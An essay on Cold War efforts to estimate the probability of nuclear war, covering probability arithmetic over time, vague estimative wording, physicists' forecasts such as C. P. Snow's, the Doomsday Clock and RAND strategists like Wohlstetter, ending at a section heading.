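# Who could claim expertise on the probability of nuclear war during the Cold War

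## The question, its parts and the people who answered it

During the Cold War between the United States and the Soviet Union, from the late 1940s to 1991, people in several professions tried to judge how likely a nuclear war was. Physicists who had worked on the first atomic bombs publicly warned about it. Civilian analysts modelled it, officers planned how to fight it, presidents and their advisers weighed the risk during crises, and political scientists at universities studied it. Some of them estimated a probability, but their estimates disagreed, and later estimates have not converged. In *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* (2019), the risk analyst James Scouras found that assessments range from zero to certainty and rest largely on intuition.

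An estimate of the probability of nuclear war is a subjective probability, a measure of how strongly a person believes it will happen. An insurer's figure for house fires, by contrast, is based on a measured frequency. Nobody could measure the frequency of nuclear wars, because the only one, in 1945, took place when a single country had the bomb. The chance of another depended on how political crises arise, what a few leaders would decide, electronic equipment and the discipline of military units. This made it a composite question whose parts belonged to different fields, and an expert in one could be a layman in the rest.

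### Which war, and over what period

"Nuclear war" covers events ranging from a demonstration shot that kills almost nobody to an exchange that empties both arsenals. In *Framing the Questions*, Scouras counts any detonation anywhere in the world, intended or accidental, except a test, because any use might draw in the major nuclear states. In *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) count only a nuclear attack by one state on another, so an accidental explosion matters only if it sets off such an attack. The probability under the wider definition must be at least as high as under the narrower one, so two people who agreed on every fact could still give different figures.

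Most Cold War argument concerned a war between the two superpowers, whose leaders were preoccupied with large-scale, intentional use of nuclear weapons. Even so, people were often vague about which event they meant. President John F. Kennedy said the odds during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had been between one in three and even, but, as Scouras notes, he was referring to the Soviets going to war and did not specify a nuclear war.

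A probability also needs a period. The engineer Martin Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, refuses to use the phrase "the probability of a nuclear war" at all, since it makes no sense until someone says whether it means the chance in a year, a decade or a lifetime. The arithmetic shows how much this matters. Let *p* be the annual probability, the chance that nuclear war begins in a given year if none has begun before. The chance of getting through one year without war is 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting through *T* years in a row is that number multiplied by itself *T* times. The cumulative probability, the chance of at least one nuclear war over the whole period, is what remains:

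P = 1 − (1 − p)^T

If the chance of nuclear war is 1% a year, the chance of avoiding one for ten years is 0.99^10, or about 0.904, which leaves a 9.6% chance of war. The chance of war rises to 33.1% over 40 years, roughly the time from the first Soviet atomic test to the fall of the Berlin Wall, and to 63.4% over a century.

| Annual probability | 10 years | 40 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
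| 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.9% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 33.1% | 63.4% |
| 10% | 65.1% | 98.5% | above 99.9% |

Two people who both put the risk of nuclear war at 1% a year could therefore call it very unlikely, if they were thinking of next year, or more likely than not, if they were thinking of the next hundred years. Hellman uses the same arithmetic to argue that even a crude estimate would be useful. A society could accept a risk of one in a hundred million a year, which is comparable to that of an extinction-level asteroid. At 1% a year, a child born today has less than an even chance of avoiding nuclear war over an 85-year life.

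The formula assumes that the risk stays the same from year to year, but it varied. Hellman thinks it likely that the worst month of the Cuban crisis accounted for more than a tenth of all the risk in the sixty-six years after 1955. When the risk varies, each year needs its own *p*, and the chance of avoiding nuclear war over the whole period is the product of the chances of avoiding it in each year. If one of forty years carried a 30% risk and each of the others 0.1%, the cumulative probability would be 32.7%, close to what a steady 1% a year would give. A single figure for the whole Cold War therefore cannot show whether the danger was constant or concentrated in a short period.

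Words were no clearer than undated numbers. In March 1951 American intelligence agencies judged in an estimate that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, in *Words of Estimative Probability*, recalls that a State Department official asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent, who sat on the board that had approved the estimate, answered about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This surprised the official, who had read the phrase as meaning much lower odds. Kent then asked his colleagues on the board, who had all agreed to the wording, and their answers ran from 20–80 to 80–20. A survey that David Wark reported in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* found general agreement about the meaning of "probable" and its equivalents but much disagreement about other such terms.

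### Deterrence and the routes to war

Both superpowers relied on deterrence, preventing an attack by threatening unacceptable retaliation. Each spread its weapons among bombers, land-based missiles and submarines so that no surprise attack could destroy them all. Deterrence works on a government that is considering an attack, so it bears most directly on deliberate war, a nuclear war that a government starts by a considered decision. Escalation, false warning or misjudgement could also lead to inadvertent war, which leaders had not set out to fight. There could also be an accidental detonation, a nuclear explosion that nobody ordered, which might or might not lead to war.

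Specialists have drawn finer distinctions. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), a study for the US Department of Defense, lists seven classes of nuclear war: preventive, preemptive, escalatory, catalytic, accidental, unauthorized and misinformed. Some cases fit more than one class. Preemptive war is hard to classify because a leader who strikes first for fear that the enemy is about to do so acts deliberately, but may be acting on a mistaken belief. The economist Thomas Schelling had already written about false alarms, and about third parties who might provoke a war by mischief, in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*.

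The routes to nuclear war mattered because a remedy for one could make another more likely. Narang and Sagan recount in *The Fragile Balance of Terror* that the strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued in 1958 for forces that could survive a Soviet surprise attack, but warned that his own strategy would increase "the accident problem". Bruce Blair found the same conflict inside American and Soviet command systems. *A Limit to Safety* (2023), published by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, quotes him as saying that measures that made a deliberate launch fast competed with measures that made an aberrant one unlikely. Anyone who gave a single probability had to weigh the routes against each other, and people tended to look hardest at the one they feared most. Time magazine sorted the arms-control experts of its day into hawks, who feared that American weakness would bring war,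 doves, who feared that the arms race would, and owls, who feared mistake and miscalculation.

### Five sub-questions

The composite question breaks down into at least five parts, and a different mix of people had the best claim to know about each.

- How often do serious crises occur? Diplomatic historians, political scientists and officials who had managed crises knew most about this. They had few cases to work with. Hellman counts only one major crisis, the Cuban one, in the sixty-six years from 1955, with lesser confrontations such as the one in Berlin in October 1961, when Soviet and American tanks faced each other at Checkpoint Charlie.
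- Would leaders in a crisis choose war? Presidents and their advisers had seen such decisions from the inside, at least on their own side. Strategists approached the matter through game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose. Scholars still have no agreed answer: *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) describes one camp for whom nuclear use is so remote that states can enter a crisis with little fear of it, and another for whom escalation is highly plausible.
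- Do warning systems and weapons fail? Here engineers and physicists had real data and could set numerical standards. American designers, for example, worked to a rule that if a warhead's explosive went off at a single point, the chance of a nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a million. False alarms also left records. Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, used data from NORAD, the North American air defence command, and concluded that an alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur about half the time during a lengthy crisis. That result holds only if the superpowers would launch on warning, before any warhead had landed, and no alarm log could settle whether they would.
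- Do orders and safeguards hold? Commanders knew the procedures, and students of organisations knew how procedures break down. During the Cuban crisis the US Air Force sent up fighters from Alaska to protect a lost American spy plane. They carried nuclear air-to-air missiles, and the only remaining control on those was the discipline of the individual pilots.
- Does the first use of a nuclear weapon lead to full-scale war? This was the part with the least evidence, because no war had ever involved nuclear weapons on both sides. Planners could calculate what a strike would destroy. To guess whether a government would then escalate or back down, analysts in the 1960s came to rely more heavily on war games, as the National Academies recount.

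The answers affect one another. Baum and colleagues stress that a false alarm is more dangerous in a crisis than on a quiet day, because officers who already expect an attack are more likely to believe that one is under way. No one profession covered these connections. Engineers assessed the safety of the weapons with some care, but the National Academies found that few assessments looked in detail at how an accident during an intense crisis might lead to war. Later analysts tried to combine the parts by multiplying the probabilities of each step from a first incident to full-scale war.

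### The claimants and what they were allowed to know

Physicists had designed the weapons. Since 1947 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine that came out of their movement, has carried a Doomsday Clock, which represents the nearness of catastrophe as minutes to midnight. Civilian strategists, many of them at the RAND Corporation, a research institute founded in 1948, offered game theory and systems analysis, which compares military choices by their modelled costs and effects under stated assumptions. Military planners, above all in the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, knew the war plans and the forces that would carry them out. Officials such as Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, had made the decisions. Political scientists and psychologists studied how wars begin, how organisations fail and how people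 judge under pressure. Critics of all these groups held that nobody was an expert on the probability of nuclear war.

Secrecy gave these groups very unequal access to the evidence. On 24 November 1961, during the Berlin crisis, a failure in the North American warning system led SAC to alert its stations around the world and rush planes loaded with hydrogen bombs onto the runways. The *New York Times* published an account the following April. Goldstein and Miller quoted this account in *Accidental War* and wrote that there were no experts on the subject, only students who read the newspapers and the RAND reports. That fairly described the position of outsiders, which improved slowly. In 2013, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler's *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* still found little public data on how often American warning alarms had been referred to the emergency conferences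 that evaluate them, though some figures existed for 1977 to 1983.

Insiders also lacked important information. In a transcript at the National Security Archive, a Soviet speaker recalls that none of his country's diplomats, not even its top ambassadors, knew its military doctrine. The Americans who considered invading Cuba in 1962 did not know that Soviet troops there had battlefield nuclear weapons, which came out only in 1992. They also did not know that Soviet submarines near the island carried nuclear torpedoes. A report that one captain had ordered his torpedo made ready appeared in 2002, and historians dispute how close he came to firing it. Kennedy and Bundy estimated the danger without this information. Scouras cautions, rightly it seems, that they may have already allowed for such possibilities, so we cannot tell whether the information would have raised or lowered their estimates.

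Kent distinguished facts that an adversary knows and hides from decisions it has not yet made. Spies and satellites can help with the hidden facts. But if Moscow had not yet decided in March 1951 whether to attack Yugoslavia, there was no decision for them to uncover, and an estimator with every clearance was estimating much as a well-read outsider would.

The division has outlasted the Cold War. The National Academies used public sources for the first part of their study, but the second part was a classified report, released to the public in an unclassified edition. A reader without a clearance can only partly check the reasoning in such work.

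### Three kinds of claim to expertise

A person who gives a probability of nuclear war, and expects others to take it seriously, may be relying on any of three claims.

One way to claim expertise on the probability of nuclear war was to know part of the question well. A weapons designer, a missile officer and a specialist on Soviet politics could all make this claim honestly. But their knowledge supported estimates only for the parts they knew, and an overall estimate required the other parts too. In 2005 the office of Senator Richard Lugar asked seventy-nine specialists, each an expert on some aspect of nuclear policy, for the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years. Their answers ranged from 0 to 100%. In Scouras's view, the survey confused what such a group might know together, if it could reach a consensus, with the sum of what its members knew separately.

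Another claim to expertise is having a sound method for combining scattered knowledge into one answer to the whole question. Systems analysis was meant to do this, at least for choices among weapons. So is probabilistic risk assessment, an engineering technique that estimates the chance of a disaster from the steps that would lead to it. A method deserves trust if its assumptions fit the case and competent people who apply it separately get similar results. In *Reflections*, Scouras looked back on a study of four approaches, including case studies and risk assessment, and concluded that none was sufficient by itself.

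The last basis for claiming expertise is a record of accurate forecasts. The test is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, so about one in ten of the events a forecaster puts at 10% should occur. Nobody could build such a record on nuclear war itself. A forecast of 1% for next year could be right whether or not war came, and a forecaster who was badly wrong might be killed in the war. The record has to come from smaller, more frequent events, and from forecasts definite enough to score. The 1951 estimate on Yugoslavia named an event and a year, and no invasion came. But it gave the likelihood in a phrase that the people who wrote it took to mean anything from 20% to 80%, so nobody could have said how far off it was.

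## Physicists: the case from knowledge of the weapons

Scientists were writing about atomic weapons long before any government tried to build one. *Out of the Nuclear Shadow* (2015) traces their warnings back to 1903, when Frederick Soddy, who had studied with Ernest Rutherford how one element turns into another, described the power that would fall to whoever released the energy stored in atoms. When the bomb came in 1945, the people who understood it were its makers, and for some years hardly anyone else could check what they said. According to Dissent's *Arms and the Man*, an attack on self-styled realists in foreign policy, the only people who might count as experts on nuclear weapons were the physicists and engineers who had invented them.

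Bernard Feld stacked graphite bricks for the early chain-reaction experiments as a graduate student and later worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the bomb. Thirty years later, his *Nuclear proliferation* (Feld, 1975) summarised the position of the postwar scientists' movement. No country could keep a monopoly of the bomb, because trained scientists elsewhere could discover the same physics. No defence would be good enough, because anything short of complete protection meant disaster. The movement concluded that the only safe course was strict international control of the materials that go into bombs. The claim about secrecy was borne out in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. General Leslie Groves, who directed the bomb project, had thought the Soviet Union might need up to twenty years to catch up, while many of his scientists had expected it to take about five.

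Some physicists also had access to secrets. In *Scientists, Foreign Policy, and Politics* (1962), the political scientist Warner Schilling counted eighteen scientists on the committee that advised the president, and about seventy-five scientists and engineers who worked part time for it and for the president's science adviser at the end of 1958. The government could withdraw this access, as it did in 1954 when it revoked the clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos.

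Physicists knew from all this what other countries could build and what a war would do, but not how often governments would go to war. To estimate the probability of war, many relied on an argument about time.

### How a steady risk adds up

If the annual probability of nuclear war stays above some fixed level, however low, the chance of avoiding war shrinks towards zero as the years pass. Physicists had a familiar model for this in radioactive decay. Nobody can say when a particular atom will decay, but a constant chance per year gives it a half-life, the time by which the odds of decay reach even. A peace that runs a constant annual risk *p* has a half-life too:

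half-life = ln 2 / −ln(1 − p), or roughly 0.69 / p when p is small

If the chance of nuclear war is 1% a year, the chance of having avoided one falls to half after 69 years. At 2% a year, it takes 34 years. About forty years after Hiroshima, Hellman called for a new way of thinking about war, based on "the equations which govern survival in the nuclear age".

Physicists still use this argument. In 2026 the Nobel laureate David Gross put the risk of nuclear war at 2% a year, though Particle News reports that he called the figure crude and non-rigorous. He also spoke of a 35-year outlook, which is about how long a 2% annual risk takes to reach a 50% cumulative chance. Slashdot's headline, *Nobel Prize-Winning Physicist Predicts Humankind Won't Survive Another 50 Years*, was stronger than his estimate. At 2% a year, the average wait for a nuclear war is fifty years, but the chance of one within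 fifty years is only 64%, and it need not kill everybody.

The arithmetic is sound, and anyone can check it without a degree in physics, but it assumes that the annual risk does not fade away. If the risk starts at 1% a year and falls by a tenth every year, the cumulative probability never rises above about 9.5%, even over an unlimited future. Treaties, better safeguards and caution learned in crises might have lowered the real risk, while new weapons and new nuclear states might have raised it. Physicists could judge only some of these effects from their knowledge of the weapons.

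### The Doomsday Clock

The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* first carried the Doomsday Clock on its cover in June 1947. The artist Martyl Langsdorf, whose husband was a physicist on the bomb project, drew it with the hands at seven minutes to midnight because that looked right on the page. Eugene Rabinowitch, the biophysicist who edited the magazine, then decided when to move the hands. He based his decisions on weapons tests, treaties and relations between the superpowers, which he followed through the many scientists and officials he knew. He set the clock at three minutes in 1949, after the Soviet test, and at two in 1953, when both sides had begun testing thermonuclear weapons. In 1960 he moved it back to seven. A board took over the decision after he died in 1973.

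Nobody has ever defined how much risk a minute on the Doomsday Clock represents. The settings rank 1953 as more dangerous than 1960, but they do not show whether the risk was a tenth higher or ten times higher. The hands represent neither a probability nor a length of time, so no course of events could prove a setting wrong. The present setting, 85 seconds to midnight, cannot be compared with those of the 1950s as a measure of nuclear danger, because the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has also considered climate change and other hazards since 2007.

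The clock's hands stood at seven minutes to midnight throughout the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, and their next move, in 1963, was back to twelve. The magazine came out about once a month, so it could not have kept up with a thirteen-day confrontation that was mostly over before the public knew how serious it was. Rabinowitch also meant the clock to show lasting changes in the level of danger and to ignore the ups and downs of diplomacy. That is a reasonable thing to track, but it leaves out the month to which Hellman attributed so much of the risk.

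### C. P. Snow's ten years

The most famous forecast with a date came from C. P. Snow, a novelist who had trained as a scientist and done research at the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge. During the Second World War he helped to pick physicists for the British bomb project. He also had some record as a forecaster. According to the introduction to his last book, *The Physicists* (1980), he wrote an editorial in May 1939 to calm exaggerated fears of what ordinary bombing would do, and was proved right. That September he wrote another, about uranium, titled "A new means of destruction".

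In December 1960 Snow spoke to the American Association for the Advancement of Science in New York. *Science* printed the address, "The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science", the following month. Snow urged the nuclear powers to accept some restriction of their weapons, beginning with an agreement to stop tests, and acknowledged that this carried risks. Without such a restriction, he said, the arms race would speed up and other countries would join it. Within six years at most China and several other states would have a stock of bombs, and within ten years at most "some of those bombs are going off". Snow called this a certainty. He said that scientists knew it more directly than any politician and so had a duty to say it.

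People usually remember Snow's forecast in another form. In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling (2005) attributed that version to the front page of the *New York Times*, whose report may have sharpened what Snow said.

| | Snow's address | The version in Schelling's lecture |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Some nuclear bombs going off | Thermonuclear war |
| Condition | No test agreement, a faster arms race, more nuclear states | No drastic cut in nuclear arms |
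| Period | Ten years at most | Within the decade |
| Strength | A certainty, resting on "statistical truth" | A "mathematical certainty" |

The differences affect how the forecast should be judged. The nuclear powers made no drastic cuts in the 1960s and no thermonuclear war followed, so the version in the lecture failed. Schelling remarked that by 2005 the world had seen this certainty "compounded more than four times". Snow's own version failed less clearly, because one of his conditions was only half met. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a partial test ban in 1963, which stopped their tests everywhere except underground. China did test a bomb in 1964, within Snow's six years, but "several other states" did not follow it.

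Snow's conclusion would not have followed even if every condition had been met. His premise was that if enough states made enough weapons, accident, folly or madness would eventually set some of them off. That may be true, but predicting when requires an estimate of how likely an explosion is each year. A 95% chance of at least one explosion in ten years requires an annual probability of about 26%, and a 99% chance requires about 37%. Snow gave no annual figure and no reason to think it was that high.

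Snow's forecast depended on the chance that any one weapon would go off by accident as well as on the number of weapons, and he had no figure for that chance. Suppose that each weapon in an arsenal of 20,000, roughly the size of the American one at the time, independently has one chance in a million of going off by accident in a given year. The chance of at least one accidental detonation in ten years is then about 18%. If the chance per weapon is one in ten thousand, a detonation within the decade is almost certain. In the accidents at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and Thule in Greenland in 1968, the conventional explosive in American hydrogen bombs went off without a nuclear yield. Even an accidental nuclear detonation would not necessarily have led to war.

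### Szilard, Feld and Platt

Leo Szilard, who had conceived the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, told students at nine American colleges that the chances of getting through the next decade without war were "slim". The *Bulletin* reprinted the speech, *Are We on the Road to War?*, in April 1962 (Szilard, 1962). His reasons came from the behavior of the American and Soviet governments, not from physics. He thought that both were following the line of least resistance into an unlimited arms race, and that each judged its own conduct too kindly to notice. He had more direct contact with the Soviets than most commentators, having talked with the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev for two hours in 1960 and spent weeks in Moscow in private conversation with Soviet scientists.

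Szilard was candid about the limits of this knowledge. When American-backed exiles invaded Cuba in 1961, he expected that if the United States intervened openly, the Soviet Union might respond in the Middle East. He later heard from a Texas oil man, who seemed to have it on good authority, that the Soviets would have moved into West Berlin. The war he feared did not come in the next decade, though the Cuban missile crisis, six months after the speech was printed, brought it closer than at any other time. "Slim" is as vague as the "serious possibility" of 1951, so it is hard to say how wrong he was. He had also said that war was inevitable only if the two countries went on behaving as they were.

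Other physicists also based their warnings on human behaviour. In a 1959 speech, *The Dangers of the Nuclear Age*, which the Empire Club of Canada has preserved, the radar pioneer Robert Watson-Watt said the true dangers lay in the human mind and its fallibility. An engineer who has watched equipment and operators fail may know more about fallibility than most people, but that knowledge comes from experience of organisations rather than from nuclear physics.

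In *Human Values and the Technology of Weapons* (1972), Feld declined to join the prophets of doom because he thought nobody had enough data on the forces driving and restraining the growth of destruction to make reliable predictions. By May 1985 he was more willing to predict, and told Congress that somebody was likely to use a nuclear weapon in a conflict before the end of the century, according to the newspaper report *N-weapon use 'likely within 15 years'*. Nobody did, but one wrong prediction about an event he called only "likely" proves little about his judgment.

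The physicists' collective statements were even less precise. In 1978 about thirty specialists met in Toronto under the auspices of Pugwash, an international movement of scientists concerned with nuclear weapons, to assess the chance of nuclear war by 2000. When reporters asked them to rate it, they agreed that there was a serious danger. NZPA-Reuter reported this as a high chance, under the headline *Experts agree chances are high of nuclear war*.

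Feld addressed the objection that earlier warnings had not come true. In his 1975 article he conceded that there were far fewer nuclear-armed states than he and his colleagues had expected to be capable of making the bomb. Because the forecast counted states able to build the bomb, whether or not they did, it may have been more accurate than this comparison suggests. He also credited the scientists' incessant warnings with helping to prevent both nuclear war and the spread of the bomb. The Federation of American Scientists, which grew out of the same movement, likewise counted forty years without nuclear war among the movement's successes. If the warnings did help, the absence of war is no evidence against them. But this argument requires evidence that leaders held back because of what physicists told them, and Feld asserted that link without showing it.

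In his 1969 essay *What We Must Do*, the biophysicist John Platt argued that scientists should do more than give warnings. He proposed organising them on the model of antisubmarine research and the atomic project of the 1940s. Both had succeeded, but everyone on those teams wanted the same result and could find out within months whether a device worked.

### The case against carrying authority over

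Physicists acknowledged early on that their authority had limits. In 1945, the physicist Henry Smyth wrote in the official account of the bomb project that the questions raised by the bomb were political and social, not technical. *Scientists, Politics, and the Bomb*, an October 1962 article in Air & Space Forces Magazine about a book by the political scientist Robert Gilpin, cited Smyth's words and added that a scientist has no "peculiar gifts" of political insight. The Air Force's supporters had an interest in whose advice the government took, but Smyth's remark did not come from them.

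Albert Wohlstetter, the RAND strategist, made the fullest case against the physicists' claim to expertise in "Scientists, Seers and Strategy", published in *Foreign Affairs* in April 1963. Snow was one of his targets. Wohlstetter argued that decisions about whether to stop testing, build a defence or disperse bombers depend partly on how a device performs, but also on costs, how forces operate, how an adversary responds and what a government wants. Skill in physics is good evidence of competence to judge the device's performance. Judging the other matters requires study of operations, costs and likely countermoves, which most of the physicists who made public pronouncements had not done. Their statements on those matters therefore deserved only as much belief as the evidence they offered.

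Wohlstetter objected that eminent scientists asked to be trusted because of their standing when they should have applied scientific method to the strategic question. That criticism seems right about Snow, who told a hall full of scientists that they knew the outcome without showing his reasoning. It applies less to the accumulation argument, which doesn't depend on trusting physicists.

In December 1963 Wohlstetter added that people should be "extremely skeptical" when a sweeping prediction comes tied to a call for urgent and sweeping action (Zarate and Sokolski 2009, *Nuclear Heuristics*). Szilard's speech fits this description, since it ended by asking people to pledge 2% of their income to campaign contributions. Such an appeal is a reason to examine the forecast more closely, but it does not make the forecast false. Wohlstetter's own 1958 warning that deterrence was more delicate than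 people supposed also came with a programme of expensive measures to make it safer.

Schilling was more interested in why scientists strayed beyond their subject, and he found that the habit had served governments well. In 1935 British officials asked Watson-Watt whether radio waves could destroy aircraft or their crews. He replied that they could not, but that they might be used to find aircraft, which led to radar. During the war one scientist at the radar laboratory in Massachusetts made a habit of setting requests aside until Washington explained what they were for. Schilling called this the "whole problem approach", and it set no clear limit on the questions scientists could take up. At Oppenheimer's security hearing in 1954 the chairman, Gordon Gray, asked the physicist Jerrold Zacharias whether an official would be wrong to tell scientists on an electronics study to keep out of foreign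 policy. Zacharias said he would not direct a study that was restricted to electronics. Glenn Seaborg, the chemist who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, thought it might be easier to teach politics to a scientist than science to a politician.

This made it hard for the person receiving the advice to tell a technical finding from a political preference. Agreement among the experts did not guarantee that their advice was purely technical. German physicists concluded during the Second World War that no country could build an atomic bomb in time to use it. Some of them said afterwards that political considerations had partly shaped their advice, which an official with no training in physics could not have known.

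### The physicists' reply

Feld granted most of this. He wrote in 1972 that the problems of weapons control were "mainly political", but that each had an essential technical part. He claimed only that understanding this part was necessary, not that it was sufficient. That claim is hard to fault, and it is much more modest than Snow's.

In 1964 *Scientific American* published "National Security and the Nuclear-Test Ban" by Jerome Wiesner, an engineer who had been Kennedy's science adviser, and Herbert York, a physicist who had directed a weapons laboratory and then the Pentagon's research. Both had seen the secret programmes from the inside. They pointed out that American military power had grown steadily since the Second World War, but so had the damage an enemy could do to the United States, and they judged that this dilemma had "no technical solution". An attacker could answer a new defence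 with decoys and more warheads, a point that returned in the later dispute over anti-ballistic missiles. If no defence could protect the cities, any plan that assumed protected cities was a bad plan, whatever its author knew about Soviet politics. But this technical judgement concerned the damage a war would do and whether new weapons could make the country safer, and it left open how likely anyone was to start a war.

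The British physicist P. M. S. Blackett challenged the strategists' own credentials. He had won a Nobel Prize for his work on cosmic rays, but his wartime work was more relevant to this question. His group had applied scientific method to the war against German submarines and found, from sailing records, that large convoys lost a smaller share of their ships than small ones. The Navy could test this finding by sailing larger convoys. In "Critique of Some Contemporary Defence Thinking" (1961), Blackett complained that the American strategists had copied the form of such work without basing it on experience. Their conclusions rested on guesses about how ready the Soviet leaders were to attack, which no calculation had tested.

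This is a fair answer to anyone who took Wohlstetter's critique to show that the strategists were the experts instead, because the physicists' lack of knowledge about Soviet decisions does not imply that anyone else had it. But Blackett's preferred policy had the same weakness. It relied on an untested judgement that a fairly small force that could be relied on to retaliate would deter the Soviet leaders from attacking.

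Doubts about the strategists spread well beyond the physicists. An essay in The New York Review of Books questioned whether they had done much good by applying "slide rules and computers to equations of military power", and noted that many of them worked at institutes that could not survive long without government contracts. In 1985 Lord Zuckerman, a zoologist and former chief scientific adviser to the British government, was still arguing in the same magazine that civilian strategists had received more attention than scientists with practical experience of weapons.

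## Civilian strategists: the case from method

Wohlstetter criticised the physicists in 1963 for offering their standing in place of evidence. He believed that he and his colleagues had a better basis for their claims. No general or diplomat had commanded or ended a nuclear war, so the civilian strategists argued that the lessons of earlier wars might not apply and that disciplined analysis was the best substitute for experience. An analyst would write down assumptions, work out what followed from them, ask how an intelligent enemy would respond, and let colleagues look for mistakes.

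Four people became the best-known advocates of this approach. Bernard Brodie, a scholar of naval strategy, edited *The Absolute Weapon* (1946), one of the first books on what the atomic bomb meant for war, and later joined RAND. Wohlstetter had trained in mathematical logic. Herman Kahn, a physicist by training, worked at RAND before helping found the Hudson Institute, a research centre near New York, in 1961. Schelling had spent time at RAND and taught at Harvard.

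Brodie wanted scholars to study strategy as economists study markets, because he thought neither the armed forces nor the universities treated it rigorously. Betts (1997), in *Should Strategic Studies Survive?*, judged the results mixed because theories of nuclear deterrence multiplied while empirical studies of war lagged behind. Theorists of nuclear war had no data comparable to the thousands of sales against which an economist can check a theory of prices.

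### From hunting submarines to comparing bombers

The method grew out of the wartime work that made Blackett's name. In 1941 British aircraft were attacking German submarines with depth charges set to explode a hundred feet down, on the assumption that submarines had two minutes to dive. American Heritage's *Scientists At War*, a history of RAND's origins, describes how Blackett and his colleagues went through the combat records. Aircraft could hit submarines that were still near the surface, but those that had reached a hundred feet usually escaped because the pilot no longer knew where they were. Crews reset the charges to twenty-five feet, and the results improved so much that captured Germans thought the British had a new explosive.

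Systems analysts at RAND still relied on calculation, but they had no combat records for the war they were studying. They chose an objective, such as being able to retaliate after a surprise attack, and listed the forces that might achieve it. They then estimated what each force would cost and how it would perform, assumed the enemy would respond as cleverly as possible, and compared what a fixed budget would buy. Many of the inputs were forecasts about weapons that did not yet exist.

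Game theory let analysts treat the enemy's response mathematically. In its best-known example, two prisoners in separate cells must each decide whether to inform on the other. Each does better by informing, whatever the other does, so both inform and both serve longer sentences than if both had kept quiet. Analysts saw the same pattern in the arms race, where building more weapons took the place of informing. But the result depends on how much each side values each outcome. John Williams, who ran RAND's mathematics division, recognised that mathematicians knew nothing about what governments valued, and persuaded RAND to hire economists and social scientists who might find out. Analysts could not use the mathematics to correct any mistakes these specialists made about Moscow.

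In December 1951, RAND began a secret study of the hydrogen bomb. The analysts drew circles for the area each bomb would destroy and laid them over maps. They found that fifty-five bombs of twenty megatons, each equal to twenty million tons of TNT, would wipe out the fifty largest Soviet cities and kill 35 million people. Even attacks designed to hit industry and spare civilians would kill ten or eleven million. Brodie, who worked on the study, concluded that an exchange of such weapons would be "national suicide". These calculations gave both governments a strong reason to avoid war, but could not establish how often they would come close to one.

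### "The Delicate Balance of Terror"

The best-known example of the method is *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter 1958), which argued that a country could deter an attack only if it could strike back after suffering one. Wohlstetter called this a capability to strike second. He was disputing a widespread belief that general war had become extremely unlikely because both superpowers had hydrogen bombs. On his argument, a large force that the enemy could destroy on the ground might deter less than a small one that would survive.

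Wohlstetter identified six hurdles, all of which a force had to clear to retaliate. It had to operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the first attack, receive a decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory with enough fuel, get through the air defences, and destroy its targets despite any shelters. A strength at one hurdle could be a weakness at another. Submarines, for example, were hard to find but also hard to send orders to.

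Numbers did much of the work in his argument:

| Question | Wohlstetter's answer |
|---|---|
| If the Soviets had 10,000 missiles and the United States had ten bombers in separate, very strong shelters, how likely was a bomber to survive? | About one chance in a million |
| How much of the time were American bombers in the air? | About 4%, though many people believed that a third of the force was always flying |
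| How did the cost of an unprotected bomber squadron compare with the cost of destroying it? | At least ten to one in the attacker's favour |
| How many half-megaton weapons would kill half the people in a city of 900,000? | Five without shelters, about 60 with blast shelters, and possibly over 1,000 with deep rock shelters |

Wohlstetter's cost comparison shows how he worked. A squadron with its supporting aircraft cost about $500 million over five years, and a Soviet missile perhaps $16 million, a ratio of about thirty to one. Missiles could fail or miss, so an attacker would need several for each squadron, and he reduced the ratio accordingly. Anyone who doubted the result could change a figure and recalculate.

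These calculations corrected some bad mistakes. The columnist Joseph Alsop had argued that a surprise attack was impossible because the Soviets would have to hit 400 American bases in NATO countries. Wohlstetter said that figure was more than ten times too high. Blackett had written in 1956 that a hydrogen bomb small enough for an intercontinental missile seemed unlikely. Such a bomb was already being developed in secret, and Wohlstetter said this invalidated Blackett's calculations. As a RAND analyst with access to classified work, Wohlstetter had an advantage on this question over Blackett, a Nobel laureate.

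Wohlstetter openly acknowledged that his own inputs were weak. Colleagues who reviewed early claims about missiles and aircraft found large errors, nearly all of them optimistic. The estimated cost of one missile, for example, rose from about $35,000 in 1949 to about $2 million in 1957.

The argument also depended on a judgement about Soviet leaders that no engineer could supply. Even if a Soviet surprise attack could destroy most of the American force, war would follow only if those leaders knew this, trusted their calculations, could bear retaliation by the surviving forces and thought that waiting would be worse. Wohlstetter argued that these conditions might be met. Russia had recovered from losing more than 20 million people in the Second World War. Defeat in a regional war, a revolt in Eastern Europe or fear of an American attack might make a first strike the "sensible choice" for Moscow.

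Wohlstetter had a good reason to consider the worst plausible enemy. He complained that other writers assumed "Western-preferred Soviet strategies", in which the attackers flew over the Arctic and set off every alarm. A planner should prepare for a more capable opponent. But planning against such an opponent is different from estimating how the actual enemy will behave, and Wohlstetter had no way to calculate one from the other.

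He gave no probability. He thought it made little sense to discuss the likelihood of general war without specifying both sides' forces and the attacker's alternatives. He also argued that the chances of small and large wars were connected, because any fighting between the great powers made a general war more likely. This was a better account of the composite question than most people gave. But he also wrote that general war was "likely" without a deterrent, a claim that rested on his view of Soviet intentions.

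### Accidents and the decisions that follow them

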